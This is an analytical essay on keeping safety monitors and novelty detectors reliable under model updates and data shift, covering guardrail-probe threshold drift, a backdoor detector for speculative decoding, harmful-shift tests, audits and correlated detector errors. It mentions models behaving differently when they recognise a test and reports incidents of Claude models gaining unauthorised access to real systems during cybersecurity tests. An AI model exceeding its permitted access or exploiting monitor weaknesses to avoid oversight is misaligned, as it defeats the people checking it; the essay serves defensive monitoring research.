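A monitor that reads a model's internal activity can drift even if users keep sending the same prompts, because updating the model changes that activity. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set their thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate. They then replaced the model with a newer public version without changing the probe or the threshold. They did this for 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, which gave 18 tests. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged the results over 1,000 different splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets.

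In the first phase, all the original models were base models, which have learned only to continue text. Most of the updates replaced them with versions trained to follow instructions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 tests. In the worst case, updating Mistral 7B raised it from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores followed a bell curve with a constant spread, this increase would require a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other test showed a larger change.

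The extra false alarms could particularly affect users who ask about sensitive subjects. Shire and Kim also tried 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. A probe in the middle of the network flagged 5.3% of these before the Mistral update and 48% after it.

Changes were milder in the second phase, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 3 of 9 tests. In two of them, it rose to about 2.3 and 5.9 times its earlier level. In the third, it fell to about a twentieth, and detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who watched only the number of alerts might have mistaken this for an improvement. The AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

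The second phase is probably closer to practice, since a company that already offers a chat model will usually replace it with another chat model. But Shire and Kim cannot attribute the difference to the kind of update, because they also changed how the probe read the prompts. When they tried another way of reading them, three of the nine second-phase tests gave a different result. Across all 18 tests, the false-alarm rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 with a 1% target and in 6 with a 5% target.

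Even a small update intended to improve safety can push a monitor's false-alarm rate far above its target. Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B on safety examples. After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. They ran each kind of training only once, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain.

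### Three health checks

Shire and Kim compared ways to find out whether an update has damaged a monitor. They counted a monitor as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. The comparison covered 156 combinations of a first-phase test and a network layer, and on average about 103 of them were damaged.

| Check | What it compares before and after the update | Damaged monitors flagged | Undamaged monitors cleared |
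|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | How well the monitor ranks labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | Mean and spread of harmless scores, relative to the threshold | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | The whole distribution of harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim took these criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), which studied damage to the ranking itself and found that fine-tuning often causes it, while compressing the model mostly does not. The information that the monitor needs usually survives in the model, but no longer in the place the monitor reads. The AUROC rule can detect this damage, but it misses a shift that moves harmful and harmless scores together.

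The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the opposite weakness. It reacts to a change anywhere in the distribution of scores, including changes far below the threshold that cause no false alarms, so it raised an alarm for almost half of the undamaged monitors. The estimated false-alarm rate does better because it measures only the share of scores above the threshold. It is calculated by fitting a bell curve to the scores of stored harmless prompts and finding how much of the curve is above the threshold. Counting the stored prompts that scored above the threshold worked about as well, flagging 93.6% of damaged monitors and clearing 88.6% of the others.

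Engineers can use the same prompts to correct the threshold. In all nine first-phase tests, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold, which brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target without new labels. This supports the view that engineers can test the assumption while the system runs, and shows that the test should measure the rate they care about.

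A model update is relatively easy to test because the operator can run the same prompts through the old and new models, so only the model differs. Stored prompts would not reveal a change in users, which was the problem in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues. Shire and Kim studied only public models with at most nine billion parameters, and they assumed that an operator would leave the monitor untouched after an update. Still, their result shows that drawing prompts from the same distribution before and after an update is not enough to keep the threshold valid, because the guarantee requires the scores to stay the same.

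### A change of workload

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examined a detector for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model until a secret trigger activates them. The detector monitors the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor becomes active, the large model's output usually diverges from the clean draft model's proposals, so more of them are rejected. An unusually low acceptance rate is therefore a warning sign.

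The normal acceptance rate depends on the task. Without any trigger, it averaged about 0.83 on school mathematics problems and 0.68 on summaries of news articles, because the draft model predicts the steps of a calculation more easily than the wording of a summary. The detector still separated normal from triggered responses well on both tasks, with an AUROC of 1.000 for mathematics and 0.874 for summaries. The AUROC was 0.979 for conversation and 0.965 for programming.

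Wen and colleagues conclude that a change of workload leaves the signal intact but makes the threshold wrong. They do not report the false-alarm rate when a threshold set on one workload is used on another, but an example shows how high it could be. Suppose acceptance rates on mathematics follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, a figure invented for this example. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms on mathematics would then be 0.70. The average acceptance rate for harmless summaries is below that, so the detector would flag more than half of those summaries.

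Wen and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold on recent, representative traffic. This supports, in a limited way, the view that abstention can cope with change if the system has access to deployment inputs. Recent traffic gives a good estimate of the normal acceptance rate if almost all of it is harmless. If an attacker contributes a large share, the new threshold will let the attack through. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, so the results do not show how well the detector would find one that nobody knew about.

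### A lost signal, a misplaced threshold and too little data

The four studies contain three kinds of failure that need different remedies. In the first, the scores no longer separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. On Llama 3, for example, one detector in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.09 for a family of jailbreak prompts, which means it usually ranked them as less suspicious than harmless prompts. No threshold on that score can help, so engineers have to retrain or replace the detector. In the second, the scores separate the inputs well on average but not at a strict threshold, as with the agent monitor that had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught nothing.

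A misplaced threshold is easier to repair. The scores still separate the two groups, but both groups' scores have shifted, as happened after most of the damaging model updates. Engineers can restore the false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold using harmless examples from the new conditions. This can lower the detection rate, so they have to measure that separately.

With too little calibration data, engineers cannot tell whether a threshold is misplaced. The browser agent's monitor may have had a good signal, but 23 safe cases were too few to support any threshold at the required confidence. Solving this requires more independent cases, because extra steps from the same tasks would add little evidence.

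Most of these monitors were trained to detect harm, a better target than novelty, but their thresholds still drifted. So a better target does not remove the calibration problem in practice either.

### A measurement that would settle the dispute

The studies show that thresholds can fail in experiments as well as in theory. They do not show how common such failures are, because in each study the researchers chose the change and applied it to stored data. None of the studies followed a monitor in service over time.

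The nearest thing to a field measurement comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a monitor for dangerous requests in shadow deployment, meaning it scored real traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. These flags include correct ones, and nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate on real users' prompts cannot have been much above 0.05%. This result does not establish whether the rate stayed low after later changes to the model or its users, or how many harmful requests the monitor missed.

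To settle the dispute, companies would have to publish such measurements repeatedly and for many monitors. Each month, people would label a random sample of inputs without seeing the scores, and the company would compare the actual false-alarm rate with the intended one. It would also record when it updated the model, gained a new group of users or changed the threshold, and when any detector that keeps adapting in service updated itself. About 2,000 harmless inputs would be enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%, because the expected number of flags would be 20 or 40, with a standard deviation of about 4 to 6.

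Misses would be much harder to measure. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will usually contain none. Reviewers could sample more heavily just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for this, but they would still need a very large sample to find harmful inputs with low scores.

The companies would also have to choose the monitors before they knew the results, because researchers are more likely to publish striking failures and companies are more likely to publish successes. The most useful result would be the share of months when the actual false-alarm rate was more than double or less than half the intended rate. If that share were 2% and most of the bad months followed a known update, a routine check after each update would probably be enough. If it were 40% and the bad months followed no pattern, a threshold set before launch would give little assurance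 about the false-alarm rate afterwards.

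## Whether unlabelled data can tell harmful change from harmless change

Labelling a random sample of inputs every month costs money, and in some fields the labels come too late. Engineers would therefore like to repair a detector using only the unlabelled inputs they already receive. To do this, they must distinguish changes that raise the error rate from changes that do not, but the same unlabelled data can be consistent with both.

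### The same inputs with two error rates

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked when a classifier's accuracy on new data can be estimated without labels. They assumed that the exact distribution of old inputs and answers is known, as is the exact distribution of new inputs, which is far more than an engineer knows. Even then, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between the new inputs and their answers.

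To see why, suppose that the answers are yes or no and that two relations, A and B, remain possible. Consider a classifier that answers "no" on inputs where "yes" is more probable under A than under B, and "yes" on inputs where it is less probable. This classifier makes more errors if A is true than if B is true, but the available data are the same in both cases, so no method can give the right error rate in both.

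For example, suppose a clinic's classifier diagnoses influenza in every patient who coughs and in nobody else. Half of past patients had influenza. Of these, 90% coughed, as did 30% of the others, so the error rate was 20%. The share of patients who cough then rises from 60% to 78%. If influenza has become more common but its symptoms are the same (a label shift), 80% of patients now have it and the error rate falls to 14%. If instead another clinic has started to refer its coughing patients, and a patient with a cough is as likely to have influenza as before (a covariate shift), the error rate rises to about 22%. An engineer who knew which shift had occurred could calculate the new error rate from the old labelled records, but the new records have no labels and look the same in both cases.

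Garg and colleagues also proposed an estimate based on the classifier's confidence. They choose a confidence level so that the share of old examples below it equals the old error rate. The share of new inputs below the same level is then the estimated new error rate. This estimate is correct if confident wrong answers and unconfident right answers are equally common in the new data. On several alternative collections of ImageNet images, the best version was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. It was less accurate on the kind of data a novelty detector is meant to handle, where familiar classes include new subtypes, as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog is given others. On one set of animal classes, the estimate's average error was 4.2 points for familiar subtypes and 11.4 for new ones.

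### Two worlds with identical scores

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies similar reasoning to a detector's threshold. Suppose the threshold gives a 10% false-alarm rate on old familiar data, and 10,000 new inputs arrive. In one case, 500 of them are novel, and their scores have the same distribution as those of familiar inputs above the threshold. The other 9,500 are familiar and unchanged, so 950 of them score above the threshold, for a total of 1,450. In the other case, no input is novel, but the familiar data have drifted so that 1,450 inputs score above the threshold, and the scores have the same distribution as in the first case.

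An operator who sees only the scores cannot tell these worlds apart, so any rule for resetting the threshold must behave the same way in both. To keep false alarms at 10% in the world without novelty, the rule can flag at most 1,000 of the 1,450 inputs, or 69%. In the world with novelty, the novel inputs and the high-scoring familiar ones have the same distribution of scores, so the rule flags about 69% of each group, including about 345 of the 500 novel inputs. An operator with labels would have left the threshold alone in that world and caught all 500, with false alarms still at 10%.

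In general, let α be the permitted false-alarm rate and π the share of inputs that are novel in the world with novelty. The inputs above the old threshold make up π + α(1 − π) of the stream, and the rule may flag only a share α of the stream. It can therefore detect at most this share of the novelty:

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

With α = 10%, this ceiling is 92% if 1% of inputs are novel, 69% if 5% are, and 53% if 10% are. A stricter false-alarm limit lowers the ceiling. If 5% of inputs are novel, reducing α to 1% lowers it to 17%.

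Unlike the learnability theorems, this limit holds no matter how many unlabelled inputs arrive. It does not contradict the guarantee for Rejectron, which limits false alarms only on familiar inputs that have not drifted. The limit also describes a worst case. If the novel inputs scored far above all the familiar ones, they would be among the highest 1,000 and the rule would catch them all. A second score that measures something else might also distinguish the two worlds, but the same limit would apply to novel inputs that resembled unusual familiar ones on both scores.

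### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

The paper's experiments covered 96 combinations of datasets and networks for images, text and documents, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. A threshold set once on training data gave an average rate of 19.4%, or 1.94 times the target. The main cause was a difference in the spread of the networks' features between training and test data. Correcting only the average of the features did not help. Correcting both the average and the spread removed about 75% of the excess false alarms when the true test values were available, but only about 38% when the method had to estimate them from the stream.

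A threshold set on held-out familiar test examples gave the intended 10%, so part of the excess may come from calibrating on training examples rather than from a change in the world.

Some detectors are designed to adapt by learning from their own decisions. One type keeps a memory of the inputs it scored as most novel and gives higher scores to later inputs that resemble them. It adds a fixed share of each batch to this memory, so a batch without any novelty adds only familiar inputs. Similar inputs then get higher scores and become more likely to enter the memory too. The paper calls this self-poisoning.

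Let ρ be the share of the memory that consists of familiar inputs. In the experiments, the share of new entries that were familiar closely followed a straight line, a + bρ. The composition of the memory settles when this share equals ρ, which happens at

ρ = a / (1 − b).

Over all the tests, a was 0.048 and b was 0.947, so ρ is about 91%. When novel inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, familiar inputs did fill more than 90% of the memory. The AUROC was on average 0.163 lower with the memory than without it, and 0.114 lower in a repetition with new random seeds. The detectors with the memory also ended up flagging almost nothing.

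The combined figures do not separate two causes. When 1% of inputs were novel, a was 0.94 and b was 0.03. There were too few novel inputs to fill the fixed share, so the memory filled with familiar inputs regardless of what it already held. When half of the inputs were novel, a was 0.02 and b was 0.90. Feedback from the memory mattered much more in this case, but the formula gives a familiar share of only 20%.

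The paper's remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed reserve of familiar examples, not with the memory. A candidate enters the memory only if its conformal p-value is below about 0.006. This removes both causes, because there is no fixed share to fill and the memory cannot affect what enters it. In the paper's main tests, familiar inputs never exceeded 11.1% of the memory, and the average false-alarm rate was 5.6%. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the novel inputs, but the attacker can still make them harder to detect. When a simulated attacker moved each novel input halfway towards its nearest familiar example, the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 4.1%.

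However, the cleaner memory did not improve detection. In the median test, the detector caught 11 percentage points fewer of the novel examples than one that ignored the memory and used the full false-alarm allowance on its original score. The reserve also consisted of held-out familiar examples from the test data, and an operator facing drift may not have such examples. The experiment shows how to keep a memory from corrupting a detector, but it does not show that the detector needs a memory.

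### A limit on the total number of flags

For an operator with only outdated calibration data, the paper proposes a correction that limits the share of the input stream the system flags. Suppose at most 5% of inputs are novel, so at least 95% are familiar. If the system flags 9.5% of all inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most 9.5% / 95% = 10%, even if every flag is a false alarm. In general, to keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the system may flag at most a share α(1 − u) of inputs, where u is an upper limit on the share that are novel. This works however the familiar data have drifted and whatever the novel inputs look like, as long as the novel share does not exceed u and recent inputs are representative of the stream.

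An operator can set u as a matter of policy or estimate it from the stream. Without drift, about half of familiar inputs have a conformal p-value above ½. If only 45% of inputs in the stream do, and the shortfall is assumed to come from novelty, then an estimated 10% of inputs are novel, and u is that estimate plus a margin for sampling error. Drift that raises familiar scores increases the shortfall and makes u too high, which is safe. But u may be too low if drift lowers familiar scores or if many novel inputs look ordinary, and unlabelled data cannot rule out either possibility.

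The paper tested this correction in 1,695 cases in which no more than 10% of inputs were novel and drift had raised the false-alarm rate to at least 12%. After correction, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. In the median case, the system detected 67% as much novelty as it would have with a threshold set on current familiar data. Repeating the test with new random seeds gave 63%.

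The two-worlds theorem does not explain all of this loss. The average false-alarm rate was less than half of the permitted 10%, partly because of the margin for sampling error. Most of the novel inputs were also easier to detect than the theorem's worst case. The correction is also unsuitable when novelty is common. If half of the inputs are novel, the system is allowed to flag at most 5% of all inputs, so it can catch at most a tenth of the novel ones.

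### Classifiers trained to disagree

Other methods leave the threshold alone and test whether a shift is harmful. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces such a test, Detectron, based on the idea behind Rejectron. Detectron trains a new classifier to be correct on the old data but to disagree with the deployed model on a small batch of new inputs. One old example has more weight in training than all the new inputs together, so the new classifier should disagree only where it can still be correct on the old data. Detectron then removes the inputs on which the two disagree and trains another classifier on the rest, up to a total of five classifiers.

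The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagreed with the deployed model. Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 familiar batches of the same size and raises a shift alarm if the new batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of their shares. The assumption is that classifiers that fit the old data mostly agree where the deployed model is reliable and can easily disagree where it is not.

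Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that lowered accuracy. With only ten tissue images from a new hospital, it detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. It detected the subtler shift from CIFAR-10 to a newer collection of similar images 37% of the time with ten images and 83% with 50. These results show that Detectron is sensitive, but because all three shifts were harmful, they don't show whether it ignores harmless changes. Their theorem shows that greater disagreement on new inputs implies a covariate shift, but not that the shift is harmful.

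*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes how Detectron can react to a harmless shift. Suppose all the inputs move into a region where the deployed model is still always right but there are few old examples. Another classifier can fit the old data and still disagree with the deployed model there, which triggers an alarm. In the paper's experiment on a US health survey, about 60% of Detectron's alarms on batches of 2,000 or more were false. But Detectron also raised alarms on 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 inputs with no shift, when its calibration should have limited this to about 5%. The calibration apparently failed in that experiment, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about how Detectron handles harmless shifts.

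Detectron may also miss a harmful change. If the available classifiers are very simple, perhaps none can fit the old data and disagree with the deployed model, even where the model is wrong. Detectron cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs do not change.

### Predicting where the model is wrong

Amoukou and colleagues instead use a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. They build on a test from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, that uses the true errors. This test tracks the average error since deployment and raises an alarm when it is clearly above the original average by more than a chosen tolerance. Like the tests of exchangeability, it limits the chance of ever raising a false shift alarm, but it reacts only to harmful changes. It works for any type of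 shift, provided some correct answers arrive, immediately or later. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether the average error has risen.

Replacing the true errors with predicted ones would remove the need for labels, but the predictions may be inaccurate. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the predictions only to mark inputs that probably have a large error. They set the cut-off on old labelled data so that fewer than 20% of the marked inputs have a small true error, and then monitor the share of new inputs that are marked.

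Suppose that 15% of old inputs had a large error, and that the second model marked 10% of old inputs correctly and another 2% by mistake. If it marks 20% of new inputs, and still marks at most 2% by mistake, then at least 18% of new inputs have a large error. This is more than the original 15%, so the shift is harmful. The method assumes that mistaken marks do not become more common. This assumption held in only about half of the tests, but when it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point.

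In one experiment, Amoukou and colleagues left parts of four datasets out of training and reintroduced them during deployment. Their test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors, so a fairly poor predictor of error can be useful if it ranks inputs well enough.

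They also trained an income classifier for each US state and evaluated it on other states and later years. The test detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but only 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm is therefore informative, but its absence is little reassurance. The second model learns from past errors, so it could miss a new kind of error on familiar-looking inputs.

### A test for tabular foundation models

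Detectron requires training new classifiers, which is impractical for some recent models of tabular data, such as prior-fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN learns from millions of artificial tables. Given a user's labelled table, it then predicts the labels of new rows without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduced CALD, a disagreement test for these networks.

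CALD briefly adjusts the last part of the network to predict the correct labels for a fixed set of familiar rows, called the anchor, and to change its predictions on a new batch. If the new rows resemble the anchor, these aims conflict and the anchor loss, which measures prediction error on the anchor, stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can change its predictions for them without much effect on its predictions for the anchor, so the anchor loss falls. CALD repeats this on 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is in the lowest 5% of the results.

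If familiar batches are exchangeable and engineers fix all the settings in advance, the chance of a false alarm on an unshifted batch is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover the main published results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average performance. Their proof that shifted data lower the anchor loss applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets they checked. The predicted difference in conflict between the two aims still appeared in direct measurements on nine of the ten.

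Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% on the seventh. With TabPFN, it detected only 19% of shifted batches on the tissue images and 46% on a collection of bird photographs.

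Results on harmless shifts were much more mixed. On hospital readmissions, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but CALD raised an alarm on 92% of batches with TabPFN and on all of them with TabICL. On bank marketing data, it raised an alarm on nearly every batch with both networks. Those alarms are less clearly false, because accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just short of the threshold for a harmful shift.

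Averaged over the datasets, CALD with TabICL detected 95% of harmful batches and correctly raised no alarm on 57% of harmless ones. A much simpler test, based on the network's highest class probability, achieved 95% and 45%. The whole difference came from one dataset of adult incomes, on which accuracy rose by 9.4 points. On the other six harmless datasets, the simple test did slightly better.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why such a test cannot perfectly separate harmful change from harmless change. Accuracy changes only if the shift alters the share of inputs the model gets wrong. CALD also responds to changes among inputs the model gets right, because these can alter the conflict between its two aims.

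### Evidence for the assumptions

Each method relies on an assumption that unlabelled deployment data cannot confirm, but other evidence can make it more or less plausible.

| Method | Extra assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy estimate of Garg and colleagues | Confident errors and unconfident correct answers remain equally common | Accurate estimates after similar changes in the past |
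| Limit on flags in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* | The share of novel inputs is at most u | A random sample of current inputs, labelled as familiar or novel |
| Detectron, from Ginsberg and colleagues | Classifiers that fit the old data disagree much more where the model is unreliable | Alarms after past harmful changes and none after harmless ones |
| Error prediction by Amoukou and colleagues | Mistaken marks do not become more common | Correct answers for a random sample of the inputs it marks |
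| CALD, from Nguyen and colleagues | Harmful shifts lower the anchor loss and harmless ones do not | Tests on past changes of both kinds, with settings fixed in advance |

Past changes are useful evidence only if the next change resembles them. A hospital that has tested Detectron on scans from five other hospitals has good reason to use it at a sixth, but much less reason to trust it when a new disease appears. Labels from current inputs are stronger evidence, and a small number can be enough. If an expert finds no novel inputs in a random sample of 59, an operator can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the stream is novel.

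In the two-worlds example, ten labels would probably be enough to show whether novelty is present. If it is, 500 of the 1,450 inputs above the old threshold are novel, or about 34%. An expert who examined ten of these inputs at random would have about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one novel input. In the world without novelty, the expert would find none. No number of unlabelled scores could distinguish the two worlds. The labels can do so only if the expert can recognise novel inputs that the detector scores like unusual familiar ones.

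## Which checks do not depend on the detector's own assumptions

Expert labels and several other checks provide evidence from outside the detector. Each check makes assumptions that also need checking, and this regress ends only if some of those assumptions are easier to defend than the assumption that the data have not changed.

| Check | What it measures | What it assumes | When it gives a result | How it fails |
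|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Share of accepted inputs that the system got wrong | A random draw and correct labels | After days or weeks, or years for rare failures | A change comes after the audit, or failures are too rare to find |
| Planted novel cases | Miss rate on chosen kinds of novelty | Real novelty resembles the planted cases | Within hours | Novelty arrives of a kind that nobody planted |
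| Trusted reference cases | Changes in the system's scores | The stored cases cover the inputs that matter | Right after an update | The inputs change, not the system |
| Second detector | Strangeness by a different score | Its misses differ from those of the existing detector | Immediately | Both detectors miss the same inputs |
| Operating limits | Whether conditions are within a permitted range | Sound engineering analysis and working sensors | Immediately | The danger lies inside the limits |
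| Outside review | Whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims | Enough access and adequate methods | After months | The evidence is incomplete or the methods are too weak |

### Random audits

In a random audit, people label a random sample of the inputs that the system accepted and count the failures, meaning the wrong answers that reached a user. Suppose the true failure rate is r or higher. Each audited case is then clean with a probability of at most 1 − r, so the chance that all n cases are clean is at most (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of r with confidence 1 − δ, this chance must be no more than δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − r), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

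n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − r).

Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or higher at 95% confidence takes 59 cases with no failures. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one case in the sample fails, ruling out 5% takes 93 cases instead of 59.

Gao uses the same formula to find the smallest calibration set that can support a threshold. A statement with this kind of confidence requires cases drawn independently from the distribution it describes; as Gao notes, exchangeable cases are not enough. An auditor can meet this requirement by choosing at random among the inputs that the system accepted, however much those inputs differ from the calibration data or depend on one another.

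Audits are slow when failures are rare. If a system accepts 1,000 inputs a day and people label 1% of them, labeling 59 inputs takes six days and labeling 299 takes a month, but labeling 30,000 would take more than eight years.

The result also describes only the average over the audited period. Suppose the system makes no errors for 29 days and then, after a shift, gets 20% of inputs wrong on the thirtieth. The failure rate for the month is 0.67%, so a certificate that it was below 1% would be correct, even though the system now fails on 20% of inputs. Gao also warns that such a bound does not extend to later redeployments.

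A detector can also have a low failure rate among accepted inputs and still have a high miss rate. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and the model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. A detector that never flags anything misses every novel input, but only 1% of its accepted inputs are failures. It has a 55% chance of passing an audit that checks 59 accepted inputs and allows no failures.

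Audits also depend on their labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a model that screens chatbot responses for harmful content. When its developers examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version, they judged only 66.6% to be genuine. The benchmark's label was wrong in 19.4% of cases, and in 18.1% the benchmark followed a different policy about what to allow (some errors had two causes). Auditors can correct such mistakes by re-examining every apparent failure. Missed failures are harder to correct, because few people re-examine a case that looked clean. If auditors recognise 80% of failures, a limit of 5% on the recorded failure rate implies a limit of 6.25% on the true rate. A larger sample does not help with a new kind of failure that auditors never recognise.

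### Planted and reference cases

Engineers can test a detector on rare events sooner by inserting novel cases with known answers into its inputs and counting how many it flags. If it flags all of 59 independent examples of one kind of novelty, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of that kind. If that kind occurred naturally in only one input in 1,000, they would need about 59,000 inputs to collect 59 examples.

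Planted cases test only the kinds of novelty that someone thought to include. A hospital that plants scans of ten rare diseases learns little about whether its detector would catch an eleventh. Planted cases may also be easier to detect than real ones because of how people made them. *HaloGuard 2.0* tries to prevent a similar problem in training data by pairing each safe response with an unsafe one of similar length and vocabulary, both generated by the same model, so that writing style does not reveal the label. A capable AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses dangers from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

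Past failures can serve as test cases that nobody had to invent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and this set contained the fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap only while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

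Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, the zero-failure bound would rule out only miss rates above 53%. They were probably more alike than a random sample, because the same outside partner had built all four tests.

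Engineers store trusted reference cases and score them again after every change to the system, as in the health checks after model updates. Rescoring them can reveal a change in the system but not in the inputs.

A reference set also needs cases that the detector should flag. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark of faults in AI agents, gave fault detectors a normal run to compare with each faulty one. The comparison helped with several faults but not with a bypassed guardrail, because working and bypassed guardrails both return "pass" on a harmless input. Their results should differ on a harmful reference input.

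### A second detector

A second detector can check every input immediately, but it helps only with inputs that the existing detector misses. Suppose each detector misses a share p of novel inputs, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss the same input is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each detector misses p = 5% of novel inputs, both miss the same input 0.25% of the time when their errors are independent and 2.6% of the time when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, each detector also misses more than half of the novel inputs that the other misses. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to about 0.7%.

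Testing the two detectors separately cannot establish that their errors are independent. To show with 95% confidence that the pair misses at most 0.25% of novel inputs, engineers need to test both on about 1,200 novel cases, and at least one detector must catch each case. That is about 20 times as many cases as they need to show that one detector misses at most 5%. Multiplying 5% by 5% cannot replace the larger test, because the calculation assumes the independence that the test would check.

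Language models, at least, often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs. An engineer who buys a better model from another company may therefore get a less independent check than expected.

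Some of this agreement arises because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models do so on the same question. But the cause makes little difference to someone who relies on two detectors, because an input that most models get wrong will probably get past both.

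These studies used exam questions, and detectors may behave differently. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the alarms of seven fraud detectors overlapped only a little, but their misses could overlap more. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict when a guardrail, a filter for harmful content, has made a mistake. These models worked on data from a new source, but were generally less useful for more accurate guardrails. Compared with always trusting the guardrail, one type of model improved accuracy by 14.4 percentage points for one guardrail and 1.2 for another. A second detector may therefore add least where the first is already good.

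Making checks deliberately different reduces the errors they share, but not by a predictable amount. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models wrote formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. On one collection of tasks, when two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time. Using two contrasting languages lowered this rate to 21.9%, and on another collection it lowered the rate from 10.1% to 5.7%. A camera and a radar probably differ more than two networks that read the same image, because they collect different physical evidence, though heavy snow could impair both.

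Shared errors also make a model a poor substitute for human auditors. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Anthropic's larger scan therefore warrants some caution, since Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude models.

### Operating limits from engineering knowledge

Engineers can derive some limits without collecting examples. If a temperature sensor is accurate only between −20°C and 60°C, the system should not rely on a reading of 75°C, whatever score the novelty detector gives it. In vehicle safety, the full set of conditions in which a system may operate is called its operational design domain.

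UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires limits of this kind. The system may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. For a maximum speed of 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, which testers verify. The car must also respond to conditions that shorten this range, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

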